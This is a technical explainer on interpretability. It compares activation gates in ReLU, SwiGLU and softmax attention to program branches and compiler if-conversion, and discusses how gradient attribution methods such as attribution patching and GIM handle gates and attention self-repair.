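Each $S_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which neurons in layer $l$ are on. If we fix these matrices, the network becomes linear, apart from an added constant. The network's gradient is the product $W_d S_{d-1} W_{d-1} \cdots S_1 W_1$, in which a zero in any $S_l$ removes every path through the corresponding neuron.

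A network's *activation pattern* lists which neurons are on and which are off, and the inputs that share a pattern form an *activation region*. In programming terms, the pattern records the result of every test, and the region contains all the inputs that would follow the same path. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that the resemblance extends to nested tests. A first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary in input space. A later-layer neuron's boundary is flat within each region that the earlier layers create, but it can bend where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. Similarly, the values a later test in a program compares can depend on which branches the program has already taken.

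A program with $n$ tests in a row has up to $2^n$ paths, although many may be impossible because the tests are related. Similarly, Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer than $2^n$ activation patterns for $n$ neurons when they examined a plane through the origin and two training images in small networks they trained to recognize handwritten digits. The number of patterns in the plane started at about $n^2/2$ and changed little during training. With 60 neurons, that is about 1,800 patterns out of more than $10^{18}$ conceivable ones. But the plane is a tiny part of the input space, and for the whole space their bound on the average number of patterns is no lower than $2^n$ when the network has fewer neurons than the image has pixels.

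Different activation patterns can also compute the same function. For example, if every neuron in a layer is off, the earlier layers don't affect the output, so patterns that differ only in those layers give the same result. Similarly, both branches of a test in a program can set a variable to 1.

### Where gates differ from branches

A program skips the branch it does not take, whereas a dense network computes every neuron, even one whose gate is zero. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their MLPs, do skip computation.)

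Another difference is that a ReLU's gate and value come from the same number. The gate switches where the value is zero, so the output never jumps. Huybrechs derives from this that a whole ReLU network can implement `if a(x) >= 0 then b(x) else c(x)` only if `b` and `c` agree wherever `a` is zero. The program with `h` and `l` from the first section breaks this rule if `h` can be any real number and the program tests whether it is positive, because `l` then jumps from 0 to 1. But if `h` is always 0 or 1, a single neuron, $l = \mathrm{ReLU}(h)$, gives the right answer.

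The restriction still leaves room for complicated algorithms. For example, the larger of two numbers is

$$\max(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) + y$$

Huybrechs combined units like this into a network that sorts 16,384 numbers exactly. Only 15.4 million of its 112 billion weights are nonzero. The network makes the same comparisons in the same places whatever the numbers are.

The smooth gates in GELU and SiLU also differ from branches because they never close completely. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use the range below zero, where a ReLU would be off. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they selected the 1% of neurons whose gate inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. They then set every negative gate input in those neurons to zero, which shuts the gate completely.

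All three models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For comparison, Kong and colleagues did the same to the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions, adding neurons until the models predicted ordinary text as badly as they had under the 1% treatment. This took 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer, depending on the model, but left the models' grammatical judgments largely intact. On eight other benchmarks, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points with the 1% treatment and about 11 with the comparison treatment. The models therefore use gates that are almost shut, and a few of these gates matter especially for grammar.

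A negative gate can reverse the sign of the value $u$. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examine a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output vector raises the score of the word "again". Its gate and input weights both point away from "again", so $g$ and $u$ can both be negative when "again" is a plausible next word. $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is then slightly negative and its product with $u$ is positive, so the neuron makes "again" more likely.

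This combination of signs occurred 17.34% of the time. In its strongest examples, "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible one. The most common combination, a positive $g$ with a negative $u$, occurred 67.7% of the time and had no obvious connection with "again". An analyst who treated the neuron as off whenever $g$ was negative would miss the cases that are easiest to interpret.

For positive inputs, how far a gate opens also matters. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the gate's response to large positive inputs makes trained SwiGLU models worse. But models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at large inputs learned about as well as SwiGLU models. Trained SwiGLU models seem to rely on this strong response because it was available during training, not because language modelling requires it.

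### How compilers turn branches into data

Compilers can rewrite a program into much the same form as a network, using a technique called *if-conversion*. It was developed for machines that carry out one operation on many numbers at once. To use such machines, a compiler has to rearrange loops, and many methods for doing this account only for data dependences. *Conversion of control dependence to data dependence* (1983) gives a systematic way to remove the control dependences. The compiler stores the result of each test in a logical variable, which becomes an input to every statement that the test controls.

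Kennedy and McKinley, in *Loop Distribution with Arbitrary Control Flow*, illustrate this with a loop in Fortran:

```
DO I = 2, N
  IF (A(I) .EQ. 0) THEN
    A(I) = B(I) + C
    D(I) = A(I-1) * E
  ENDIF
ENDDO
```

The compiler needs to move the two assignments into separate loops so that each loop can run in parallel. It cannot simply repeat the test in both, because the assignment to `A` changes the numbers that the test reads. Instead, it saves the results in an array `P`:

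```
DO I = 2, N
  P(I) = A(I) .EQ. 0
  IF (P(I)) A(I) = B(I) + C
  IF (P(I)) D(I) = A(I-1) * E
ENDDO
```

Both assignments now depend on `P` in the same way that they depend on `B` or `E`. If we represent true as 1 and false as 0, we can replace the remaining `IF` on the assignment to `A` with arithmetic:

```
A(I) = P(I)*(B(I) + C) + (1 - P(I))*A(I)
```

In this form, `P` is a gate and `B(I) + C` is a value, which the program computes even when `P` is 0.

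If an outer test fails, the program never reaches the test nested inside it, so recording the inner result as either true or false could make the wrong statement run. Kennedy and McKinley solve this with a third value, "undefined". A dense network computes every gate, so it doesn't need this value.

They also mention that recovering efficient branching code after if-conversion is hard. Researchers who want to describe a network in terms of conditions have a similar problem and no original program to compare their answer with.

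A dense network, then, resembles a program after if-conversion. Its conditions are already data dependences, so a data-only tracker over-taints the network but does not miss the gates. A gate's influence disappears only when the analyst simplifies the arithmetic. In the last line of code above, freezing the gate in a case where the test was true means replacing `P(I)` with 1:

```
A(I) = 1*(B(I) + C) + 0*A(I)
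```

The result is still correct for that case, but `P` no longer appears, so an attribution method cannot assign it any credit. Linearizing keeps `P` in the calculation but represents its influence as a slope, which can be zero or misleading.

### A switch made from one ReLU

Even a single ReLU can act as a switch for another quantity. Let $c$ be a condition that is either 0 or 1, let $v$ be a number between 0 and 10, and let

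$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(v - 10(1 - c)\bigr)$$

When $c$ is 1, the subtraction disappears and $y = v$. When $c$ is 0, the neuron subtracts 10, which brings the sum to zero or below, and $y = 0$. This gives the same result as the program `y = 0; if (c) y = v`. With $v = 5$, gradient times input gives these scores:

| | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum entering the ReLU | 5 | −5 |
| Output | 5 | 0 |
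| Score for c | 10 | 0 |
| Score for v | 5 | 0 |
| Score for the constant −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Output after switching c to its other value | 0 | 5 |

With the switch open, the scores add up to the output, but the score for $c$ is twice the amount the output would drop if $c$ were 0. This is because the slope of 10 holds only until $c$ falls to 0.5, where the output reaches zero and stops falling.

Freezing the gate does not change any of these scores. The condition $c$ is part of the sum entering the ReLU, and that sum supplies both the value and the gate, so $c$ keeps its score of 10. The claim that freezing a gate loses the condition is false in this case.

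With the switch shut, every score is zero whether or not the analyst freezes the gate, but changing $c$ to 1 would raise the output to 5. Attribution patching from the run with $c = 0$ also misses this effect, as it did with the hard switch in the first section. We cannot tell $c$ apart from an input that the neuron ignores using these scores alone. This is like a hidden implicit flow, with a shut gate in place of the branch that did not run. Restoring the gate's own derivative does not help here because the problem is saturation.

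### Frozen and true slopes

With a smooth gate, freezing does change the scores. Suppose a unit computes $f(z) = z\,G(z)$, where $G$ is the gate. By the product rule,

$$f'(z) = G(z) + z\,G'(z)$$

Freezing the gate keeps $G(z)$ and drops $z\,G'(z)$, the part of the slope that comes from the gate opening or closing.

| Unit | Output | Frozen slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU at z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
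| ReLU at z = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU at z = 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| GELU at z = −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |

ReLU has the same slope whether the gate is held fixed or allowed to vary, except at zero, because its gate is a step function that is flat on both sides. For GELU the two slopes differ by $z\,\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The gap is largest at 1 and −1, where its size is 0.242, and shrinks to 0.013 at 3 and −3. At −1 the slopes have opposite signs. GELU reaches its lowest point near −0.75, so a small increase from −1 lowers the output, although it would raise the output if the gate were held fixed.

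The true slope is accurate for small changes by definition, but for large changes it can do worse than the frozen slope. If $z$ rises from −1 to 1, GELU's output rises by exactly 1. Multiplying the change in $z$ by the true slope at −1 gives an estimate of −0.167, which has the wrong sign. The frozen slope gives 0.317, which has the right sign but is less than a third of the actual change. The frozen slope times $z$ also always equals the unit's output, so scores based on it add up, whereas the true slope times $z$ generally differs from the output.

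Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) apply the same split in *DAVE* to whole layers of vision transformers, including attention and normalization. They call the part with the gates fixed the "effective transformation" and the rest "operator variation". Their attribution method for images deliberately omits operator variation, because this variation can make the scores change a lot when the image changes only slightly. They freeze the gates to get a more stable explanation of what the network did to a particular image, but that explanation leaves out what set the gates.

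In a SwiGLU neuron, where $y = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$, the gate and the value have separate inputs. Small changes in the two have the combined effect

$$dy = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,du + u\,\mathrm{Swish}'(g)\,dg$$

Freezing $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ removes the whole $dg$ term. With $g = 1$ and $u = 3$, the output is 2.19. Gradient times input assigns 2.19 to $u$ and 2.78 to $g$, for a total of 4.98, more than twice the output. With the gate frozen, $u$ gets the full 2.19 and $g$ gets nothing. Here freezing does lose the condition, because anything that affects this neuron only through $g$ gets no credit from the neuron, even if removing that influence would make the output zero.

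The result also depends on which factor the analyst freezes. Since $\mathrm{Swish}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$, the neuron's output is the product of $g$, $\sigma(g)$ and $u$. If the analyst freezes only the sigmoid, as with a SiLU unit that has no separate gate, gradient times input assigns 2.19 to each of $g$ and $u$. The condition still receives credit, but the total is twice the output, so the analyst must decide how to divide the credit.

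### How gates and values line up in trained models

Because $g$ and $u$ both come from the residual stream, the same feature of the text can affect both. Such a feature still receives some attribution through $u$ when the analyst freezes the gate. The amount depends partly on whether the neuron's gate and input weights respond to the same features.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of the three weight vectors in every gated neuron of 12 language models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and counted two vectors as aligned if the cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. This gave six classes of neuron. The last column is calculated from their counts for the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

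| Class | Input and output weights | Gate and output weights | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | not aligned | not aligned | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | not aligned | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | not aligned | aligned | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite directions | not aligned | 3.5% |
| Depletion | opposite directions | aligned | 0.2% |
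| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | 0.1% |

Conditional enrichment is the class that looks most like a branch. Gerstner and Schütze explain it with an imaginary neuron whose input and output weights both represent "the next word is *review*" and whose gate weights represent "a verb is expected". If a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens any evidence already in the stream for or against "review". Otherwise it has little effect. If the gate is frozen, all the credit goes to the evidence about "review" and none to the expectation of a verb.

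Conditional enrichment neurons dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read. This share rose to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons.

However, weights that point in different directions can represent the same condition. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron can therefore use two very different sets of weights to detect the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call *double checking*. They suggest this makes a neuron more selective, because both checks have to succeed before it responds strongly. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well", as in "Oh, well", when its gate weights and input weights both indicate that "well" is already a likely continuation.

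Freezing loses less in a neuron like that, because the evidence for "well" still gets credit through the input weights and only its role in opening the gate is left out. The 34.7% in the table therefore cannot be taken as the share of neurons in which freezing would hide a separate condition.

It is also unclear how common double checking is, because the evidence comes from a few neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined individually. They chose their main examples for being easy to interpret, and all of them were in the last few layers. The classes also describe only the weights, not how the gates behave on real text. If a gate hardly changes from one text to the next, treating it as a constant introduces very little error, whichever way its weights point.

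## Does softmax attention choose between positions as a branch chooses between paths?

In an attention head, the QK circuit sets the attention weights, which act as gates, and the OV circuit supplies the values. A neuron's gate depends only on that neuron's own input, but the weights in a head add up to one, so raising the weight on one position lowers the weight on at least one other.

### A threshold for each position

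Consider one head at one position in the text. Let $z_j$ be its score for position $j$ and $s_j$ the attention weight that softmax produces from the scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_j}$ gives

$$s_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_j} + \sum_{k \neq j} e^{z_k}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{L_j - z_j}} = \sigma(z_j - L_j), \qquad L_j = \log \sum_{k \neq j} e^{z_k}$$

Each weight is therefore a sigmoid gate, like the one in SiLU, except that it opens around $L_j$ instead of zero. $L_j$ is the *log-sum-exp* of the other scores. Sabih and colleagues, who trace this identity to a 1989 paper by John Bridle, describe $L_j$ as a threshold that depends on the data. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the thresholds and weights are:

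| Position | Score | Threshold | Score minus threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.313 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.127 | −1.127 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.313 | −2.313 | 0.090 |

Only the first position's score is above its threshold, so only its weight is more than one half.

The identity is exact. Sabih and colleagues rewrote attention this way in two pretrained language models, SmolLM-135M and TinyLlama-1.1B, and the models predicted text exactly as well as before. GPT-2 did 0.22% worse on one test, but only because they had also replaced its GELU units with an approximation.

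The threshold is between the highest of the other scores and $\log(n-1)$ above it, where $n$ is the number of positions. With few positions, a gate is more than half open roughly when its position has the highest score. With 1,000 other positions that all have the same score, a position's score has to be 6.9 higher than theirs to get half the weight.

### Comparison with a multi-way switch

Many programming languages have a statement that chooses among several cases:

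```
switch (k)
  case 1: y = v1
  case 2: y = v2
  case 3: y = v3
```

If-conversion turns a three-way switch that sets `y` to `v1`, `v2` or `v3` into `y = p1*v1 + p2*v2 + p3*v3`, where one of the `p` variables is 1 and the others are 0. Softmax attention has the same form, but its weights can be any positive numbers that add up to one, so the head mixes values from every position. If two positions tie for the highest score, the head gives their values equal weight, whereas a switch runs only one case.

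Attention is most like a switch when it is nearly *one-hot*, meaning that one weight is close to 1 and the rest close to 0. *Sessa* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for this, which also follows from the limits on the threshold. The top weight is at least $1 - \delta$ if the highest score leads the runner-up by at least $\log\frac{n-1}{\delta}$. Guaranteeing a weight of at least 0.9 takes a lead of 3.0 among three positions and 10.6 among 4,000.

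Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, give an upper limit of $e^d/n$ on any weight, where $d$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores and $n$ is the number of positions. They measured this gap while two language models read a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B.

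At a position that attends to all 4,000 tokens, a gap of 5.69 limits the largest weight to about 7%, so the head has to average over many positions. With only 16 positions, the same gap would allow a weight of 95%. Some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and 32.74 in Gemma 7B, so they could be nearly one-hot even on the long file.

A program that finds the largest number in a list works for a list of any length. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to do a similar task on sets of up to 16 items. The head put nearly all its weight on the largest item in sets of that size, but the weight spread out in larger sets. They prove that this must eventually happen in any transformer with ordinary softmax attention and a fixed vocabulary, because the scores stay within fixed limits while the number of positions grows.

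Softmax attention would choose one position, as a branch chooses one path, if it gave all the weight to the highest score. This is called hard attention, and it corresponds to a softmax *temperature* (a number that divides all the scores before softmax) of zero. Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers with hard attention tends to work poorly. They also warn against imposing it on a trained model, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and hard attention would then give the right item no weight.

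Even in a head that averages, many gates can be almost shut. *LASER* (2024) reports that in a 2.2-billion-parameter model during training, about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20% were below 0.0000001. The first figure may partly reflect the length of the text, since equal weights over more than 1,000 positions would also be below 0.001. The second figure is better evidence that some gates are almost shut.

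### The gradient of one score

Gradient-based attribution can credit whatever determined an attention weight only if the output has a nonzero slope with respect to the attention scores. Let $y$ be the output being explained, such as a logit, let $s_k$ be the attention weight on position $k$, and let $g_k = \partial y/\partial s_k$. In the simplest case, $y$ is a weighted sum $\sum_k s_k v_k$ of single numbers $v_k$, and $g_k = v_k$.

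Raising $z_j$ opens gate $j$ and also raises the threshold of every other gate. The derivative of a sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the two effects are

$$\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial z_j} = s_j(1 - s_j), \qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial z_j} = -s_j s_k \quad (k \neq j)$$

The chain rule combines them:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = g_j s_j (1 - s_j) - \sum_{k \neq j} g_k s_j s_k$$

Because the weights add up to one, $1 - s_j$ equals the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

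$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = s_j \sum_k s_k (g_j - g_k)$$

The $k = j$ term is zero, so the sum can include it. The formula then simplifies to $s_j(g_j - \bar g)$, where $\bar g$ is the attention-weighted average of the $g_k$. A score therefore has a nonzero gradient only if its position has some attention weight and its $g_j$ differs from that average.

If three positions have scores 2, 1 and 0 and values 1, 0 and 0, the output is 0.665, and its gradients with respect to the scores are 0.223, −0.163 and −0.060. The gradients add up to zero because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

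### When one position has all the weight

If one position has nearly all the weight, the gradient with respect to every score is close to zero. This is because every other $s_k$ in the sum is tiny for that position, and the factor $s_j$ in front is tiny for any other position. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as an obstacle to training, and it is also a problem for attribution methods that use gradients.

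Suppose the scores are 10, 0 and 0 and the values are again 1, 0 and 0. The output is 0.9999. Lowering the first score to 0 makes the weights equal and reduces the output to 0.333. But the slope with respect to the first score is only 0.00009 at the starting point, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.0009, while the actual drop is 0.667. Because nearly all the attention weight is on one position, the gradient is close to zero even for the score that determined this choice.

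Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that attribution patching underestimates the effects of many queries and keys for this reason. Their fix substitutes the query or key from the other run, recomputes the softmax, and multiplies the change in each attention weight by $g_k$, so it uses slopes only from the weights onward. In the example above, this gives the correct drop of 0.667. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. On one pair of prompts for the language model Pythia-12B, the fix removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components.

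### When several positions carry the same information

The gradient can also vanish when no single position dominates. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, which give an output of 1. Removing a score means setting it so low that its position gets no weight, and softmax then divides the weight among the remaining positions.

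| Scores removed | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either of the first two scores alone doesn't change the output, but removing both reduces it to 0. An OR gate, whose output is on if at least one input is on, behaves the same way. Edin and colleagues call the compensation for a removed score *attention self-repair*.

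The gradient formula gives the same result. Both positions with weight have a value of 1, so $g_j - g_k$ is zero for that pair, and the third position has no weight. The gradient of each score is therefore zero. In practice softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Edin and colleagues prove a limit instead. If every position with a weight above $\epsilon$ has the same $g$, then for each of those positions

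$$\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\right| \le \epsilon\, s_j \sum_{k:\, s_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, the gradient with respect to each of the first two scores is 0.00495, which equals this limit for $\epsilon = 0.01$.

Here, unlike with a saturated weight, the gradient accurately reflects the effect of removing a single score. That effect is zero or nearly zero, and patching one key at a time would give the same result. But neither score gets credit, even though the output depends on having at least one of them.

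Freezing the attention weights discards all the gradients with respect to the scores. These gradients are already close to zero when one position has nearly all the weight or when the attended positions carry the same information. In those cases, freezing removes very little from the ordinary gradient, as with the shut ReLU in the previous section.

### How common is attention self-repair?

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Their datasets cover question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. The search used the sets of weights that a head produces for a single position:

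1. They ranked individual weights by $g_j s_j$ and kept the sets that contained at least one of the top 1%.
2. They discarded any set with fewer than two weights above 0.01.
3. They compared the $g_j$ of the positions with weights above 0.01. If their standard deviation was less than a tenth of their mean, they counted the set as self-repair.

Every input contained cases of self-repair. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. These are counts rather than shares, and longer inputs have more sets of weights to search. The average input was 78 tokens long in one dataset and 1,184 in another. Edin and colleagues chose the cutoffs to get a manageable number of cases to plot, so different cutoffs would change the counts.

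They then checked whether the cases behaved like the example by removing the two largest scores in each case, separately and together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the two separate removals combined. The pattern held when they doubled or halved the cutoff in the third step, although a looser cutoff admitted cases with weaker self-repair.

### Three changes to the backward pass

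Edin and colleagues developed *Gradient Interaction Modifications* (GIM) to give such scores credit. It runs the model normally but changes the gradient computation in three places during the backward pass.

GIM's first change is to recompute the attention weights at a softmax temperature of 2, which makes them more equal, and use these weights for the gradient. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third position, which has a different value, now gets more weight, so the gradient of each of the first two scores rises from 0.005 to 0.031. (If the gradient is also divided by the temperature, it rises to 0.015.) Edin and colleagues found this method by trial while looking for a gradient that approximated the effect of removing several scores at once. In their tests, it matched that effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

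The second change freezes the scaling factor in layer normalization. When an analyst removes one component from the residual stream, the stream often becomes smaller, and normalization scales up the rest. This is another form of self-repair, and freezing the factor keeps it out of the gradient. GIM therefore freezes one gate, although it is meant to recover the influence of another.

The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose $X = 3$, the query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$. Their product is 180, and setting $X$ to zero removes all of it. But gradient times input gives 360, because it credits $X$ in full through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient for query times key, attention weight times value, and gate times value in an MLP. For the SwiGLU neuron in the previous section, whose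 output was 2.19, halving reduces the total credit from 4.98 to 2.49, and both the gate and the value still receive some of it.

### Results on circuit localization

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding *circuits*, the parts of a model that do a particular task. The tasks were choosing the right name to complete a sentence, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B.

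The standard gradient method is *edge attribution patching*, which applies attribution patching to the connections between components. A variant with *integrated gradients* averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs instead of using one. GIM uses the same formula as edge attribution patching but has its own backward pass, so the two methods take about the same amount of computation.

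To score a method, the benchmark keeps only its top-ranked connections and replaces the activations passing through the rest with ones from another input. It then measures how much of the full model's preference for the right answer remains, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as in the full model. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of different sizes and computes two summary scores. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the average result, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the average distance from 1, and lower is better.

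| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explains that CPR measures how well a circuit performs, while CMD measures how closely it resembles the model. GIM had the highest CPR in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task. But a CPR of 2.13 means its circuits preferred the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model did, which can happen if a method leaves out the connections that work against the right answer. GIM only ties on CMD with the version that uses integrated gradients.

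Edin and colleagues object to CMD because it ignores whether a score is positive or negative. A method that correctly gives a harmful connection a large negative score will include it in the circuit early, which can make the circuit perform badly and worsen the method's CMD. They suggest GIM does better on CPR because it more accurately distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones. If so, the CPR result is evidence that GIM gets the signs right, but it is less clear that GIM finds conditions the other methods miss.

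### How much does the softmax change contribute?

Edin and colleagues also removed each change from GIM in turn. To save computation, they did this on a different task, scoring the input tokens by their importance to the model's answer. *Comprehensiveness* is the average drop in the output as they replace tokens with blanks, starting with the highest-scored, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the average drop when they start with the lowest-scored, so lower is better. Averaging their results over five models and six datasets gives:

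| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from halving the gradient at products and freezing the normalization, at least on this task. The softmax change made a large difference in some cases. Without it, comprehensiveness for Qwen-2.5 3B on the hate speech dataset fell from 0.63 to 0.50. In many other cases it made almost no difference, and sometimes removing it helped. Adding only the softmax change to the ordinary gradient did not help on average, as comprehensiveness went from 0.38 to 0.37.

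Self-repair can be common without affecting these scores much. A token usually influences the answer through many heads, and through values as well as attention scores, so it may rank highly even if some of its influence is missing. Edin and colleagues did not remove the changes one at a time on the circuit benchmark, where the softmax change might have a larger or smaller effect.

### One score or several?

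Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared GIM's estimates with the effect of patching one attention head at a time. GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On name completion in GPT-2, its average error for the five most important heads was 54.7% of the range of true effects, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. In a smaller test with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM was more accurate, with an error of 2.6% compared with 4.4%.

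Zhang and Wang do not take this as a refutation of GIM, since it was built to find circuits, not to predict the effect of patching single heads. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several things together. In an OR gate, that estimate should differ from the effect of changing one thing, so some disagreement with single-head patching is expected.

Edin and colleagues themselves doubt that the joint effect is always the right target. They compare self-repair to Judea Pearl's firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have killed him. Testing the soldiers separately makes both look innocent, because the prisoner dies even if one of them doesn't fire. But that result is correct if the question is what would have happened had one soldier not fired. For attention, they argue that the right target depends on whether the change being studied would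 alter several of the interacting scores or only one. GIM assumes that it always alters all of them, an assumption they call naive. For a change in an early layer, it is hard to determine which scores in later layers would be affected, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.

Suppose a query's scores against three keys are 10, 10 and 0, and the corresponding values are 1, 1 and 0. Changing the first key affects only the first score, and the output stays at almost exactly 1 even if that score falls to −10. Changing the query can lower both of the first two scores to −10, and the output then falls almost to 0. The ordinary gradient predicts almost no change in either case, which is right for the key but wrong for the query. GIM's modification to softmax increases the credit for both, although changing the key alone has almost no effect.

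The fix from Kramár and colleagues gets both cases right because it recomputes the softmax with the scores that the new key or query would produce. But it applies only to the keys and queries themselves. When a component in an earlier layer affects the output by changing the query, attribution patching still uses the slope through the softmax, which is nearly zero in this example.

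## How much information travels through gates rather than values?

The formulas for ReLU, SwiGLU and softmax show what a gate can do to a value. To measure how much a trained network relies on its gates, researchers have to change the gates without changing the values, or the reverse. An ordinary ReLU network doesn't allow this, because the same number determines both the gate and the value. The first experimenters therefore used two networks, one to set the gates and one to supply the weights.

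### Separate networks for gates and weights

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, divide a ReLU network into paths. A path starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It contributes the product of its input, its gates and its weights, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions. The *neural path feature* $\phi_p(x)$ is the input times the gates, so it equals the input if every gate on the path is open and zero otherwise. The *neural path value* $v_p$ is, despite its name, the product of the weights. The output is then

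$$f(x) = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\, v_p$$

The network that computes the absolute value of $x$ with two neurons has two paths:

| Path | Product of weights | Feature at x = 2 | Feature at x = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the neuron that reads $x$ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Through the neuron that reads $-x$ | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Multiplying each feature by its weights and adding the results gives 2 in both cases. A digit-recognition network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons already has about 210 billion paths, so the features are useful for proofs but impractical to compute.

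The weights are the same for every image, so only the features can make the output differ between images. To test how much the gates contribute, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built a *deep gated network*, which consists of two networks that have the same layout and both receive the image. The first is an ordinary ReLU network. Its gates open and close the neurons of the second, the value network, which has its own weights and produces the output.

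They compared three ways of setting the gates. The gate network either kept its random initial weights or trained alongside the value network. In the third setup, they copied the gate network from a trained ReLU network, left it unchanged, and trained the value network from scratch. Even when the gate network's weights are fixed, its gates vary from image to image. The table gives test accuracies in percent for one of their two training methods. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

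| Network and dataset | Random gates | Gates trained alongside | Gates copied from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.0 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 72.4 |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 | 80.3 |

In the last row, copying the gates recovers 12.6 of the 13.2 percentage points that separate random gates from an ordinary network. Gates copied after 10 of the 60 rounds of training gave 72%, and gates copied later did steadily better. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the information the network learns.

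That conclusion is too strong. Across the six combinations of network, dataset and training method, the copied gates recovered between 51% and 97% of the gap. The value network also learned from the same labelled images, so it could relearn whatever the discarded weights had contained. Random gates with trained weights reached 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The experiment shows that a network can replace its learned weights fairly easily if it keeps its learned gates.

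An earlier preprint, *Deep Gated Networks* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020), describes something closer to the reverse experiment, in which training only the gates gave 56% test accuracy. The dataset was presumably CIFAR-10, since the other task was to tell 4s from 7s, where 56% would be little better than guessing. Training the gates alone therefore achieved a good deal, but no more than training the weights alone.

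Gradients don't pass through hard gates, so a separate gate network needs smooth gates to be trained. An ordinary ReLU network can still learn with hard gates, because the weights that produce its values also set its gates.

### Gates as the only channel

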